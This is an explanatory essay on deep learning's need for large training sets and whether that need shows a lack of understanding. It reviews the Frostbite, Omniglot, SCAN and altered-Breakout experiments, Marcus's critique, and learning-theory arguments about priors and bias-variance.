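# Deep learning's need for data as evidence that it lacks understanding

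## What does it mean that deep learning is data-hungry?

Deep learning is a way of building computer programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The programs are artificial neural networks, which consist of many simple processing units arranged in layers and joined by connections of adjustable strength. Since 2012, deep learning has become the dominant method in image recognition, speech recognition and translation, and the chatbots of the 2020s also use it.

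A learning system is data-hungry if it needs very many examples before it performs well. The cognitive scientists Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, called neural networks "notoriously data hungry". The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, listed this first among ten limits of the method. Critics and supporters of deep learning agree that the networks of the 2010s had this need, but they disagree about what it shows. Three of the method's leading developers, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021), in *Deep Learning for AI*, named it first among the remaining difficulties and granted that people seem to generalise well from far less experience.

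### How a network learns

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) explain training with the example of a program that sorts photographs into houses, cars, people and pets. The engineers first collect a large set of photographs and label each with its category. They feed one into the network, which outputs four scores, one for each category. The scores depend on the *weights*, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of the network's connections. Before training, the weights are more or less arbitrary, so the scores are useless.

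A formula then turns the distance between these scores and the right ones into a single number, the error. For every weight, the learning algorithm works out how much the error would rise or fall if that weight were a tiny bit larger. It then moves the weight a short way in the direction that makes the error smaller:

new *w* = old *w* − η × (∂*E*/∂*w*)

Here *w* is a weight, *E* is the error, ∂*E*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes with the weight, and η is a small number that sets the length of the step. In a toy network with a single weight, suppose the output is *w* times the input and the error is half the squared distance from the right answer. With a weight of 0.5, an input of 2 and a right answer of 3, the output is 1 and the error is 2. The rate of change is (1 − 3) × 2 = −4. With η at 0.1, the weight rises by 0.4 to 0.9, the output rises to 1.8, and the error drops to 0.72.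 Real networks have millions of weights in many layers, and a procedure called backpropagation finds the rate of change for each by working backwards from the output.

In practice the algorithm averages the correction over a few examples, adjusts the weights, and repeats this with the next few until the average error stops falling. The engineers then measure performance on a *test set* of photographs not used in training. A network that does well only on its training photographs has memorised them and is of no use on new ones.

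This procedure partly explains why deep learning needs so much data. In the toy case, a step of 0.25 instead of 0.1 would have removed the error at once. But a real network uses the same weights for every photograph, and a change that suits one perfectly may worsen the scores for many others. So training makes only a small correction for each example.

A more general cause, according to Lake and colleagues, is that networks are very flexible. A network with millions of weights can represent an enormous number of different rules for getting from pixels to categories. A great many of these rules fit a handful of photographs, but most of those go wrong on the next photograph. LeCun and colleagues give the example of a Samoyed, a white dog that looks rather like a wolf. Two pictures of a Samoyed may have hardly a pixel in common if the dog's pose and surroundings differ, while pictures of a Samoyed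 and a white wolf in the same pose against the same background may be nearly identical. The raw pixels don't indicate that pose is irrelevant or that the small differences between the animals are decisive. Unless someone builds that into the network, it has to learn it from examples.

### How many examples were normal

Two image collections were the standard benchmarks. One, MNIST, consists of handwritten digits. Its training set has 60,000 images, about 6,000 for each digit, and by 2012 the best networks misclassified only about 0.2 per cent of new digits, close to the human error rate.

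ImageNet is much harder. The version used in the yearly recognition contest from 2012 onwards has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 categories, 120 of which are breeds of dog (Russakovsky, 2014). Each category has between 732 and 1,300 photographs, with an average of about 1,280. Building such a collection takes a lot of human labour. The organisers gathered candidate pictures from image search engines, then paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to check whether each picture showed the object. Several people voted on every picture, and more of them voted for a category like "Burmese cat" than for "cat", because people disagree more over fine distinctions.

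The network that made deep learning famous learned from an earlier edition of these photographs. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network with 60 million weights on about 1.3 million of them. The network's five best guesses missed the right category for 18.9 per cent of new photographs, which was a good deal better than any earlier result. The figure of 1.3 million understates how much the network processed because, as Marcus notes, the training procedure also presented many variants of each photograph, shifted, mirrored or with altered brightness. Published comparisons do not always make clear whether they count distinct photographs or presentations.

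Some training sets were larger than ImageNet. LeCun and colleagues wrote in 2015 that a typical system might have hundreds of millions of weights and hundreds of millions of labelled examples. Marcus wrote that deep learning works best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples.

Labels in particular have to be numerous because each one carries little information. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton point out that a label which picks one of *N* categories conveys at most log₂(*N*) bits. That is 3.3 bits for the ten digits of MNIST and just under 10 for the thousand categories of ImageNet. All the labels in ImageNet together carry fewer than 13 million bits, and the training procedure has to set 60 million weights with them. The photographs themselves contain vastly more information, but training on labels alone uses it only so far as it helps to tell one category from another. Learning by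 trial and error from a score, as in a video game, provides even less information to learn from, since a reward for a whole series of moves also amounts to only a few bits.

### Which data count

*Sample efficiency* is how well a learner performs for a given amount of data. Its inverse is *sample complexity*, which Bengio, LeCun and Hinton define as the number of examples a learner needs in order to generalise well. If *n*(ε) is the number of examples a learner needs to bring its error on new cases down to ε, then the learner with the smaller *n*(ε) is more sample-efficient at that level of error. This definition doesn't settle what counts as an example, and much of the debate about data hunger depends on that.

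*Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016) makes the usual comparison with people. A child who sees one picture of a giraffe in a book can recognise giraffes from then on, while the best deep learning systems need hundreds or thousands of examples. If the animal is instead a zebra, which is one of ImageNet's thousand categories, we can compare everything the child and the system have to learn from.

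People usually compare a child with a network by counting the examples each gets of the new task. By this count, the child needs one picture of a zebra, and a network starting from arbitrary weights needs about a thousand.

The child's total experience includes years of looking at horses, dogs, striped shirts and other picture books, mostly without anyone naming what was in view. The network has seen only ImageNet, about 1.3 million labelled still photographs. It is far from obvious how these two quantities compare, and the single picture in the book doesn't settle it.

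Every learner starts with something built in. Lake and colleagues report that infants of two months, and possibly younger, already expect objects to persist, hold together and move along continuous paths. The network has much less built in. Its designers arranged its connections so that it treats a shape the same way in the top left corner of a picture as in the bottom right, and it does not have to learn this from examples.

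So the claim that a child needs one example and a network needs a thousand is true if we count only examples of the new task. It doesn't show that the child needs only a thousandth of the data overall. A reviewer had raised this objection with Lake and colleagues, saying that people come to any new problem with years of experience with related problems, while the network starts from scratch. They agreed and replied that this was their point, since people never start from scratch and a machine would need a comparably rich starting point to learn as fast as they do.

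The line between experience and what is built in also depends on when one starts counting. Some defenders of deep learning regard evolution as an immense earlier phase of training, so that an infant's expectations about objects also come from data, though not the infant's own. Lake and colleagues take no firm position on how much of the starting point is innate and how much comes from early experience. A similar choice arises for networks. When a network that has already trained on a million photographs starts a new task, one can count the photographs as experience or treat the resulting weights as part of what the network begins with. Either is legitimate, provided that one does the same for the child.

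### Some terms

A learner's *prior*, or inductive bias, is whatever makes it favour some hypotheses before it sees the data. Learning from few examples is impossible without one. A single picture of a zebra doesn't show how much zebras differ from each other, so a child who can roughly tell zebras from other animals after seeing it must already have some idea of how much animals of one kind tend to vary.

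*Transfer* means using in one setting what was learned in another. Someone who learns to drive in a few hours of practice is drawing on years of watching how things move. The hours of practice count as examples of the new task, but the learner's total experience also includes those years.

*Pretraining* is a first, large-scale round of training on general data, before any particular task. Engineers can then fine-tune the network, adjusting its weights further with a small number of labelled examples of a specific task. Pretraining often needs no human labels. For example, engineers can blank out words in a text and train the network to fill them in, using the original text as the answers. In their 2015 review, LeCun and colleagues reported that pretraining was necessary for the deep networks of the time only when data sets were small. By 2021 the same three researchers considered it very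 important for generalisation, especially in language, where huge quantities of unlabelled text exist. Pretraining can reduce the number of examples needed for a new task from thousands to a few, but it does so by increasing the total data the network is trained on.

A *language model* is a network trained to predict words in text. It processes text as *tokens*, each a word or part of a word, and researchers usually measure the size of its training data in tokens.

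*One-shot learning* means learning a new concept or task from a single example, and *few-shot learning* means learning it from a handful. Both terms refer only to examples of the new task, so a few-shot learner may have had any amount of pretraining.

*In-context learning* is the form of few-shot learning that became prominent in 2020 with OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The user puts examples or instructions in the prompt, the text the model responds to, and the model picks up the task from them. For example, a prompt might list four words, each followed by the same word spelled backwards, and then a fifth word on its own. If the model responds with the fifth word spelled backwards, it has picked up the task from four examples. Unlike in the training procedure described above, no error is computed and the model's weights don't change.

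### Two claims that travel together

In the late 2010s, several critics took deep learning's need for data as a sign that it lacks understanding. They argued that people need few examples because they form a concept of what they are learning, whereas networks need many because they match patterns. The critics used *pattern matching* to mean predicting from surface regularities without a model of what produces them. This argument leads to two conclusions, both of which appear in Marcus's paper.

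One conclusion is that a data-hungry system does not understand what it deals with. Marcus writes that a network that had become good at the video game Breakout, in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall, "doesn't really understand" what a tunnel or a wall is and has learned only what to do in particular situations. This is a claim about what a trained network has learned, with the number of examples used as evidence.

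The other conclusion is that progress will stop. Marcus hedges this forecast, writing that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". The forecast depends on conditions outside the network. The supply of examples must be limited, and nobody must find a way to make do with fewer of them or to get them more cheaply. Marcus accepts that supply matters when he says that with infinite data and infinite computing power there might be little need for any other technique.

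Neither claim implies the other. A system with no understanding could keep improving for decades if the data kept coming, and a system that had formed good concepts might still stop improving because its makers ran out of training data. Testing the claim about understanding requires finding out what a trained network can do with a concept in situations unlike those in its training. The forecast depends on how much data there is, how much is needed for further improvement, and whether that amount is falling.

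## What did the critics of the late 2010s conclude, and on what evidence?

Critics of deep learning in the late 2010s based their case on more than the size of its training sets. They also changed the task after training, or reduced a network's earlier experience, and tested what it could still do. Lake and colleagues made the most detailed case of this kind, using two tasks that people learn quickly: playing an old video game and recognising the letters of a foreign alphabet.

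### Nine hundred hours of Frostbite

Frostbite is a 1983 game for the Atari console. The player steers a small figure who must build an igloo and reach it before time runs out. The figure builds the igloo by jumping on ice floes that drift across the water. Landing on a white floe adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue, and blue floes add nothing. Fish earn extra points. Snow geese, polar bears and the water are deadly.

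In 2015 researchers at DeepMind published the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned Frostbite and 48 other Atari games from the screen pixels and the score. For every screen *s* and joystick move *a*, a neural network estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future score the player can expect after making that move and playing as well as possible from then on. The program learns by playing and corrects its estimates using the points it scores. The researchers trained a new network from scratch for each of the 49 games, so nothing learned in one game carried over to another.

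The DQN reached human level or better on 29 of the 49 games. Frostbite, which requires planning far ahead, gave it particular trouble, so Lake and colleagues were arguing from one of its weak games. The program trained on 200 million frames of Frostbite, about 924 hours of play, or 38 days without a break. The professional gamer it was compared with had practised for about two hours. The DQN had almost 500 times as much practice and scored less than 10 per cent of the gamer's level. The 924 hours understate its training, because the program stored its frames and trained on each of them about eight more times.

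Later versions of the DQN eventually reached 83 and 96 per cent of the gamer's score, but they still needed a lot of practice. The version that reached 83 per cent scored below 3.5 per cent after two hours, 19 per cent after 116 hours, and 46 per cent after 231 hours. Random moves score about 1.5 per cent.

Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the paper, also tried the game themselves after watching about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. Ullman scored 3,520 points after five minutes of practice and 7,810 after fifteen. Tenenbaum scored 4,060 after five minutes and 6,710 after at most twenty. The professional gamer's average was 4,335. The trial was informal, and both players had a case to make. Each of their scores also comes from a single session, while the gamer's is an average over thirty. But these weaknesses hardly matter, because even half of Ullman's first score would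 be about twice what the improved network scored after 116 hours.

"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" grants that people bring a lifetime of other experience to Frostbite, but doubts that practice on other games would be enough to give a network the same advantage. Actor-Mimic first learned 13 Atari games by imitating expert networks, with about 18.5 hours of play for each. It then learned new games faster than an untrained DQN did, and one or two million frames were enough to reach scores that might otherwise have taken four or five million. Two million frames are about nine hours of play, while the paper's anecdotal estimate is that people reach such scores in a few minutes.

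### Changing the goal

Lake and colleagues took the hours of practice as a clue to what kind of thing the player has learned. They asked the reader to imagine playing Frostbite with different aims: get the lowest possible score, come as close as possible to 300 points without going over, beat a friend by only a little, die as quickly as possible, touch every ice floe exactly once, or teach someone else to play. A person who knows the game can attempt any of these straight away.

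A DQN would need substantial retraining if the goal changed to touching every floe exactly once. Each number *Q*(*s*, *a*) it has learned estimates future points under the usual scoring. These estimates are of little use for the new goal because they give a move's value in points but not its effects. This is *model-free* learning. A *model-based* player knows what each move leads to, for example that jumping on a white floe turns it blue and that running into a goose is fatal. It can use that knowledge to plan for any goal, and a new goal only changes which outcomes it looks for.

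"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" argued that people learn a game by building a model of it. A player of the video game Frostbite notices that ice floes change colour when stepped on, then that each change adds a piece to the igloo, then that birds do harm. Someone who watches an expert avoid the birds can conclude that they are dangerous without ever running into one.

The list of goals is a thought experiment, and the paper offers a very plausible conjecture that a competent player would adapt to them with little or no further learning. The prediction that the DQN would do badly follows more directly from how it works.

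Their other example is a successful network, which researchers at Facebook trained on between 100,000 and 200,000 scenes of stacked blocks to judge whether a tower would fall. It matched people on photographs of real towers and beat them on computer-generated ones. But it could only judge whether a tower would fall, and only for towers of two to four blocks. People can also predict what would happen if someone took away a block, glued two together or replaced one with lead. One hypothesis is that they run a rough simulation in their heads, with approximate weights and forces. Such a simulation can handle any of these changes, while a network trained to recognise unstable towers may need new training for each.

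The authors called the two kinds of learning *pattern recognition* and *model-building*. Both can produce high scores, as the block towers show, but they differ in how far the learner can go beyond the task it practised.

### One letter is enough

Handwritten characters allowed a more controlled comparison. In 2015 Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum released Omniglot, a collection of characters from 50 alphabets, with recordings of the pen movements as well as images. In their one-shot test, the participant sees one drawing of an unfamiliar character and has to find another drawing of it among twenty characters from the same alphabet. People were wrong at most 4.5 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for random guessing, and they probably could have done better, since they answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate.

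Computer systems could first train on 964 other characters from 30 background alphabets. A simple network of the kind used for photographs learned to sort these into their 964 classes, and its builders then compared the new characters using the features it had learned. Its error rate was 13.5 per cent, compared with 3.3 per cent for the researchers' own system, *Bayesian Program Learning*.

Bayesian Program Learning treats a character as a small program for drawing it. The program for a capital T might draw a short horizontal line, then a vertical line down from its middle. The system builds a program by taking simple pen movements from a library, joining them into strokes, and connecting the strokes by relations such as "starts at the end of" or "crosses". Each run of the program produces a slightly different drawing, because the program includes the ordinary variation of handwriting.

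Learning a new character means working backwards from the image to the program. The system searches for programs that could have produced it and ranks them by Bayes' rule:

*P*(program | image) ∝ *P*(image | program) × *P*(program)

The first factor on the right is the probability that this program, with its usual variation, would produce this image. The second is the system's prior probability for the program, which is high for programs made of strokes and connections that are common in the background alphabets. Suppose two programs account for the image equally well, one with two ordinary strokes and a prior of 0.001, the other with seven small, unusual strokes and a prior of 0.00001. Then the first is a hundred times as probable. To recognise the character again, the system compares how well candidate drawings fit the programs it has inferred.

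One image can be enough because the system has already learned from the background characters how much drawings of the same character typically vary from person to person.

Given a single example of a character, the same program can also draw new examples of it. Judges who had to tell its drawings from people's were right 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and only 3 of the 48 judges did reliably better than chance. The program can also split a character into strokes, invent more characters in the style of an alphabet, and make up characters without any model to follow. Judges picked out the machine's work 59, 49 and 51 per cent of the time on these three tasks, respectively. In the paper, learning a *concept* means gaining all of these abilities together from one example, as a person does.

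Three years later, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, compared the original systems with newer ones. Some of these used *meta-learning*, which means training on many tasks so that the network learns new tasks faster. One of them, the prototypical network, practised on thousands of small one-shot puzzles made up from the background characters. The authors retrained it for their own version of the test and varied the background. These are the error rates on new characters:

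| System | 30 background alphabets | The same 30, with rotated copies | 5 background alphabets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Program Learning | 3.3% | – | 4.2% |
| Simple network | 13.5% | – | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 6.0% | 30.1% |

Every system in the table gets one example of each new character, but the amount of earlier training varies. Cutting the background set from 30 alphabets to 5 reduces it from 964 characters to 146. This hardly affects Bayesian Program Learning, but it more than doubles the prototypical network's errors. Lake and colleagues consider the smaller set fairer, because most people have learned to read and write only one or a few alphabets.

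The networks did much better with more background training data. Adding rotated copies of the characters, each counted as a new character, cut the prototypical network's error rate to 6 per cent. Another network, which also trained on randomly stretched and shifted images, reached 1.5 per cent, well below the rate for people. So on this one task, extra data could make up for what the networks lacked. The progress report accepts this but argues that the networks could do only the task they had trained for, and that no new system had even attempted all five tasks together.

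Bayesian Program Learning also started with more information than the networks it was compared with. It learned from recordings of pen movements, while the networks had only images, and its designers had built in the idea that characters consist of strokes with relations between them. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are controversial, but defend them as necessary so far for learning from little background data. The result is good evidence that the right prior reduces the amount of data needed, but weaker evidence that a network couldn't acquire such a prior from experience.

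### Jumping twice

The experiments on Frostbite and Omniglot did not show how lacking a concept could create a need for examples. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, proposed an answer. They took networks' need for very large training sets as a sign that networks may lack *compositionality*, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. A person who has learned an invented verb, "to dax", also understands "dax twice" and "sing and dax". Lake and Baroni then tested networks directly for this ability.

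Their test, SCAN, is a tiny language of commands, each with a single correct sequence of actions. "Jump left" means turn left, then jump. "Jump thrice" means jump, jump, jump. The language has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 commands. They tried 180 designs of recurrent network and trained each five times. Recurrent networks, which dominated machine translation at the time, take in a command word by word and produce the actions one after another.

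The best network, trained on a random 80 per cent of the commands, got 99.8 per cent of the rest right. One design trained on only 4 per cent of the commands, roughly 840 of them, still got about 93 per cent of the others right, so it didn't seem to need much data for this test.

Then they held back every combination of one verb, "jump". Training included "jump" only by itself, but "walk", "run" and "look" in all their combinations, including "walk twice" and "run twice". To make sure that the network learned "jump", they presented it in about 10,000 of the 100,000 training rounds. Afterwards the best network got 1.2 per cent of the "jump" combinations, such as "jump twice", right.

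On the same test with "turn left", the network scored 90 per cent. The paper attributes the difference to the training data, where the action of turning left appeared in many sequences because other commands, such as "walk left", also require it. The jumping action appeared only in response to the single word "jump". Even with "turn left", some failures were odd. One network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

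The network's training data may have contained no evidence that "jump" was the same sort of word as "walk". To test this objection, a further experiment added a few "jump" combinations to the training data. After 8 different combinations, the network got 38.3 per cent of the remaining ones right. After 16 it got 77.8 per cent, and after 32 it got 88.4 per cent. A small experiment on translating English into French gave a similar result. The training data repeated the sentence "I am daxy" a thousand times, along with its translation. The network could then translate only one of eight simple sentences with "daxy" in them, such as "he is daxy" or "you are not daxy". It got all eight right with "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions.

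Repeating examples helped very little, while adding variety helped a great deal. This gives a mechanism by which a missing rule could increase the need for data. A learner that knows "*x* twice" means doing *x* and then doing it again needs to meet each new verb only once, while a learner without that rule has to meet each verb in dozens of combinations. A real language has tens of thousands of words. Lake and Baroni say only that the missing ability likely contributes to the need for very large training sets. They also stress the good results on the random division, and consider how networks achieve them a question worth asking.

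*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a follow-up, infers in a single sentence that recurrent networks lack compositional abilities because they need many examples, though it again finds that they generalise considerably. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct response to Lake and Baroni, argues that their test, SCAN, does not necessarily test for strong generalisation.

### Marcus on definitions and the training space

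Marcus brought these points together in January 2018. His own example of human learning is the word *schmister*, which he defines as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Readers can tell at once whether they have a schmister, and that their parents probably no longer do. They have seen at most one example, but they combine ideas they already have, such as *sister* and *age*, and use them like algebraic variables, which can stand for any person or number. Marcus wrote that deep learning lacked a mechanism for learning abstractions from verbal definitions. A definition doesn't supply the examples that training uses to measure errors and adjust weights.

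Marcus points to his own experiments with seven-month-old infants, who have not had the years of schooling in definitions that might explain adults' ability. The infants picked up simple abstract rules from two minutes of made-up words that no one had labelled for them.

He traces much of the trouble with networks to a weakness he had found in 1997. He trained small networks to return whatever number they received, so that *f*(12) = 12. The inputs and outputs were in binary, and all the training examples were even numbers. The networks then got some new even numbers right but failed on all the odd ones, answering 14 (1110), for example, when given 15 (1111). Even numbers always end in 0 in binary, so the networks had never had to produce a 1 in the last place. A person would have guessed from a few examples that the output always equals the input.

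Marcus argues that networks can fill gaps within the region around their training examples, which he calls the *training space*, but cannot go beyond it. He regards their need for so much data as an extension of the same problem, along with the difficulty of transfer and how easily people can fool them. If a network can only fill in between examples, its makers have to supply examples from every kind of situation it will have to handle.

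### The altered Breakout games

His evidence that such problems remained in modern networks included experiments on Breakout. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues at the company Vicarious trained A3C, a faster-learning successor to the DQN, on the ordinary game, then changed the game without training the network further. In one version the paddle sat a few pixels higher. Another had a wall in the middle of the screen that the player had to aim around. In a third, a block of bricks jumped to a new place whenever the ball hit it, and in a fourth there were no bricks, only three balls to keep in the air.

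They compared A3C with their own system, the Schema Network, which learns small rules of cause and effect, such as that a ball hitting a brick earns a point. It plans by working backwards from a reward to the moves that would produce it. With the higher paddle, the Schema Network averaged 41.4 points and A3C 0.6. With the wall the scores were 35.2 and 9.6, and with the jumping bricks 21.4 and 6.8. With three balls, where each dropped ball costs points, the Schema Network lost almost no points and A3C lost 39. A3C remained far behind even when it received the same information about objects as the Schema Network. Its score with the higher paddle rose to 11.1, and its losses with three balls halved.

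Marcus concluded from these failures that the original successes had been shallow. In a popular video, the DQN was credited with realising, after four hours of training, that the best tactic is to dig a tunnel through the bricks. Marcus replied that a player with real concepts of a wall and a paddle could cope with the paddle being moved up a little. He found the same pattern in reading comprehension. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added an irrelevant sentence to the passages that sixteen networks had to answer questions about, average accuracy fell from 75 to 36 per cent.

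The Breakout results are less conclusive than they look. Kansky and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they don't report A3C's score on the ordinary game, so readers can't tell how far it dropped. They also trained A3C on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what the DQN had for each game, so a low score may be partly due to insufficient training. One further experiment avoids this problem because both systems trained until they stopped improving. In training, hitting bricks of some colours earned a point and hitting others lost one, and the two kinds were mixed together. In the test, all the good bricks were on one side and all the bad ones on the other. The Schema Network aimed for the good side and averaged 5.8 points. A3C averaged −3.8, or 1.6 when given the information about objects. This fits the claim that A3C had not learned what causes the reward, but scores varied so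 much from game to game that the difference between 1.6 and 5.8 is not reliable.

### How firm was the wall?

Marcus's paper is more guarded than the claim it is often remembered for, that deep learning might be approaching a wall. Nine of its ten objections contain the words "thus far", as in "Deep learning thus far is data hungry". Several do not concern the number of examples, including that networks are hard to interpret, that they depend on a stable world, and that engineers cannot easily build reliable products with them. Marcus expected deep learning to remain useful where data are plentiful, and wrote that it should not disappear.

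His forecast concerned a more ambitious goal, *artificial general intelligence*, by which he meant a human-like flexibility in solving unfamiliar problems. He argued that deep learning would need other techniques to get there. The one he had advocated longest was symbol manipulation, the older approach to artificial intelligence in which programs apply explicit rules to variables. A hybrid system would use neural networks for perception and symbolic programs for inference.

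He also considered whether networks could avoid the problem by learning from unlabelled data, for example by predicting the next frame of a video. He thought this useful but insufficient, because it would remove the need for labels but still leave a data-hungry system without explicit variables. So his objection doesn't depend on the cost of labelling. It was also a prediction about networks trained on huge amounts of unlabelled material.

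Marcus cited two prominent figures within deep learning as having similar doubts. One was François Chollet, a Google researcher who created Keras, a widely used library for neural networks. In December 2017 Chollet wrote that most problems on which deep learning had brought a breakthrough, such as vision and speech, had reached diminishing returns in 2016 and 2017. This claim is closer to a measured limit than anything in the Frostbite argument, but it is narrower. Returns can diminish because a method is nearing its limit or because few errors remain to correct. According to Marcus, Chollet also made the more general point, in the closing chapters of his 2017 textbook, that networks do not extrapolate beyond their training examples.

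The other was Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped to develop backpropagation. In a 2017 paper on capsule networks, a new design for image recognition, Hinton and his co-authors Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst warned that the usual image networks might face "exponential inefficiencies that may lead to their demise". Those networks have a built-in way to handle changes in an object's position in the picture, but not changes in viewing angle. Engineers must either give the network separate detectors for each view or show it labelled examples of each. If an object can vary in four such ways, and covering each takes ten settings, there are 10⁴, or 10,000, combinations. A fifth way of varying raises the total to 100,000.

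Hinton's worry was about one type of network, and he proposed a better network in response. In an interview the same year he went further and said he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation because it depends on labelled data. He did not claim in either remark that neural networks as such cannot understand anything.

### Causes and meaning

Other critics put less weight on the number of examples. In 2018 the computer scientist Judea Pearl, known for his mathematical work on cause and effect, described deep learning's achievements as curve fitting, which means finding a formula that passes close to the data points. Marcus's list includes a similar objection, which he illustrates with children's height and vocabulary. The two rise together because children grow and learn words at the same time. A network can easily learn this correlation, but it has no built-in way to represent that making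 children taller would not teach them any words. Measuring a million more children would make the correlation more precise but would not settle whether one causes the other. On this view, a network could need very little data and still not understand cause and effect.

In a 2018 essay for the *New York Times*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made the complaint in its most general form, writing that artificial intelligence had hit "the barrier of meaning". Lake and colleagues quote the phrase at the end of their progress report and take it to mean that machines do not understand the world as people do. They offer Omniglot as a small example, because even for something as simple as a letter, no network had a concept that it could use in all the ways people do.

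### A missing ingredient or a dead end

These critics agreed that networks of the time lacked something that people have, but disagreed about whether networks could acquire it. Lake and Baroni suggested several remedies, all within deep learning, and implied no limit on what networks could learn. One remedy was to train a network in many small environments with similar rules, so that discovering the rules would help it. Another was to give it separate modules for words like "twice", or a memory in which it could store the value of a variable. They hoped that networks with compositional skills would do better at translation and many other tasks.

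Tsimenidis (2020) later restated the criticism much less cautiously in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*. He claims that networks "simply memorize billions of data" and that progress is starting to level off. He treats both as established, whereas Marcus had written "may well be" and "thus far".

Lake and colleagues took a position in between. They wanted to build on the successes of neural networks, but expected future networks to look very different, with some grasp of physics and of other minds, which might be built in or learned. They doubted that more data would be enough for the networks of the day. Still, they wrote that they could sympathise with researchers who hoped that sufficiently large training sets, rich tasks and computing power would be enough, and they thought the idea deserved exploring.

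Their doubt came from a comparison with evolution. Evolution produced brains with the right starting equipment by trying different structures over millions of years, whereas training only adjusts the weights within a structure that someone has already chosen. If the right concepts require a different structure, the critics argued, training may never find them, however many examples are used. Deep learning researchers did try new structures all the time, but they directed that search themselves.

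## Does needing many examples show a lack of understanding?

The altered games and the one-letter tests examined what a network could do once it had finished learning. The number of examples it had used is a different kind of evidence, because it concerns only how the network got there. Marcus partly keeps the two apart by listing data hunger and shallow learning as separate limits. But critics also reasoned directly from the need for examples to the missing ability, as *Rearranging the Familiar* does. In full, the argument runs roughly like this:

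1. Networks need far more examples of a new task than people do.
2. People need few because they form a concept of what they are learning.
3. A learner that only matched surface patterns would need many.
4. No other explanation of the networks' need is as good as this one.
5. So networks probably only match patterns and do not understand what they deal with.

The first three statements could all be true and the conclusion still false. To prove the conclusion, critics would also need the premise that anyone who understands a subject learned it from few examples, which is false even for people. Chess grandmasters play and study thousands of games, and nobody takes this as a sign that they don't understand chess. The critics are making an *inference to the best explanation*. They argue that a lack of understanding would explain the need for data better than anything else does, so it is probably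 the cause. The fourth statement is therefore the most open to challenge, because the inference is weaker if some other cause would produce the same need in a learner that does come to understand.

Needing many examples is much weaker evidence that a network only matches patterns if networks that learn a good concept usually need many too. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 per cent of networks that only match patterns need a thousand examples per category, but only 5 per cent of networks that learn a good concept do. Finding that a network needed a thousand then multiplies the odds that it only matches patterns by 19. If 90 per cent of the networks that learn a good concept also need a thousand, because they too start from arbitrary weights, the same finding multiplies those odds by only 1.06.

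### The cost of a weak prior

The obvious rival explanation is a weak prior. A learner that begins with few expectations about its subject has more possibilities to rule out, and it needs examples to do so. Learning theory makes this precise for a learner that chooses among a finite number of rules, or hypotheses, and settles on one that fits all its examples. It has enough examples if

*m* ≥ (ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

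Here *m* is the number of examples, *H* is the set of hypotheses the learner considers, |*H*| is the size of that set, and ln is the natural logarithm. We accept an error rate of at most ε on new cases, and a risk of at most δ that unrepresentative examples leave the learner with a hypothesis worse than that.

In the derivation of the formula, a hypothesis is bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of new cases. A bad hypothesis fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and *m* of them with probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). The probability that any bad hypothesis in the set fits all *m* examples is therefore below |*H*| × e^(−ε*m*). Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for *m* gives the formula.

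When ε and δ are both 0.05, a learner that considers 2^1000 hypotheses has ln|*H*| of about 693 and ln(1/δ) of about 3, so it needs 696/0.05, or about 13,900 examples. For a learner that considers 16 hypotheses, ln|*H*| is about 2.8, and 116 examples are enough. Both learners follow the same procedure and may end up with the same rule. The first needs 120 times as many examples only because it began with more hypotheses.

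A learner can also get this benefit without excluding hypotheses outright, by giving each one a prior probability and choosing the most probable one that fits the examples. The term ln|*H*| then becomes ln(1/*P*), where *P* is the prior probability of the right hypothesis. If *P* is 1/16, 116 examples are enough even among 2^1000 hypotheses. Bayesian Program Learning could recognise a letter after a single drawing because it had a strong prior of this kind.

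The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, but a particular learner may need fewer. It assumes that the right hypothesis is in the set and that new cases come from the same source as the training examples, so its guarantee does not cover a game in which the paddle has been moved.

The formula greatly overestimates how many examples real networks need. The ImageNet network of 2012 had 60 million weights. Stored in 32 bits each, they have 2^1,920,000,000 possible settings, so the formula gives about 7 billion photographs for the network's error rate of 18.9 per cent. The network was trained on only 1.3 million. This is probably because training favours some settings over others, which amounts to an implicit prior.

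### Bias and variance

Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat made a similar point about neural networks as early as 1992, in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. Imagine training the same kind of network many times, each time on a fresh set of examples, and asking each copy for the same prediction. *Bias* is the difference between the average prediction and the right one. *Variance* is the average squared distance of the predictions from their own average. Apart from noise in the data,

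average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A rigid learner that answers 7 whatever examples it is given has a bias of −3 and no variance. Its squared error is 9, and more data will never reduce it. A flexible learner that answers 6, 10 and 14 after three different training sets has no bias, but its variance is (16 + 0 + 16)/3, or about 10.7. Larger training sets would help, because they usually reduce variance. Another learner, whose built-in assumptions suit the problem, might answer 9, 10 and 11 after the same three training sets, and its average squared error would be about 0.7.

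Geman and his co-authors argued that a learner flexible enough for hard problems of perception would need impractically many examples, and they judged the networks of their day largely inadequate for such problems. They thought the solution was to deliberately build in bias suited to the problem. Their pessimistic forecast about data-hungry networks came a quarter of a century before Marcus's and did not rest on any claim about understanding.

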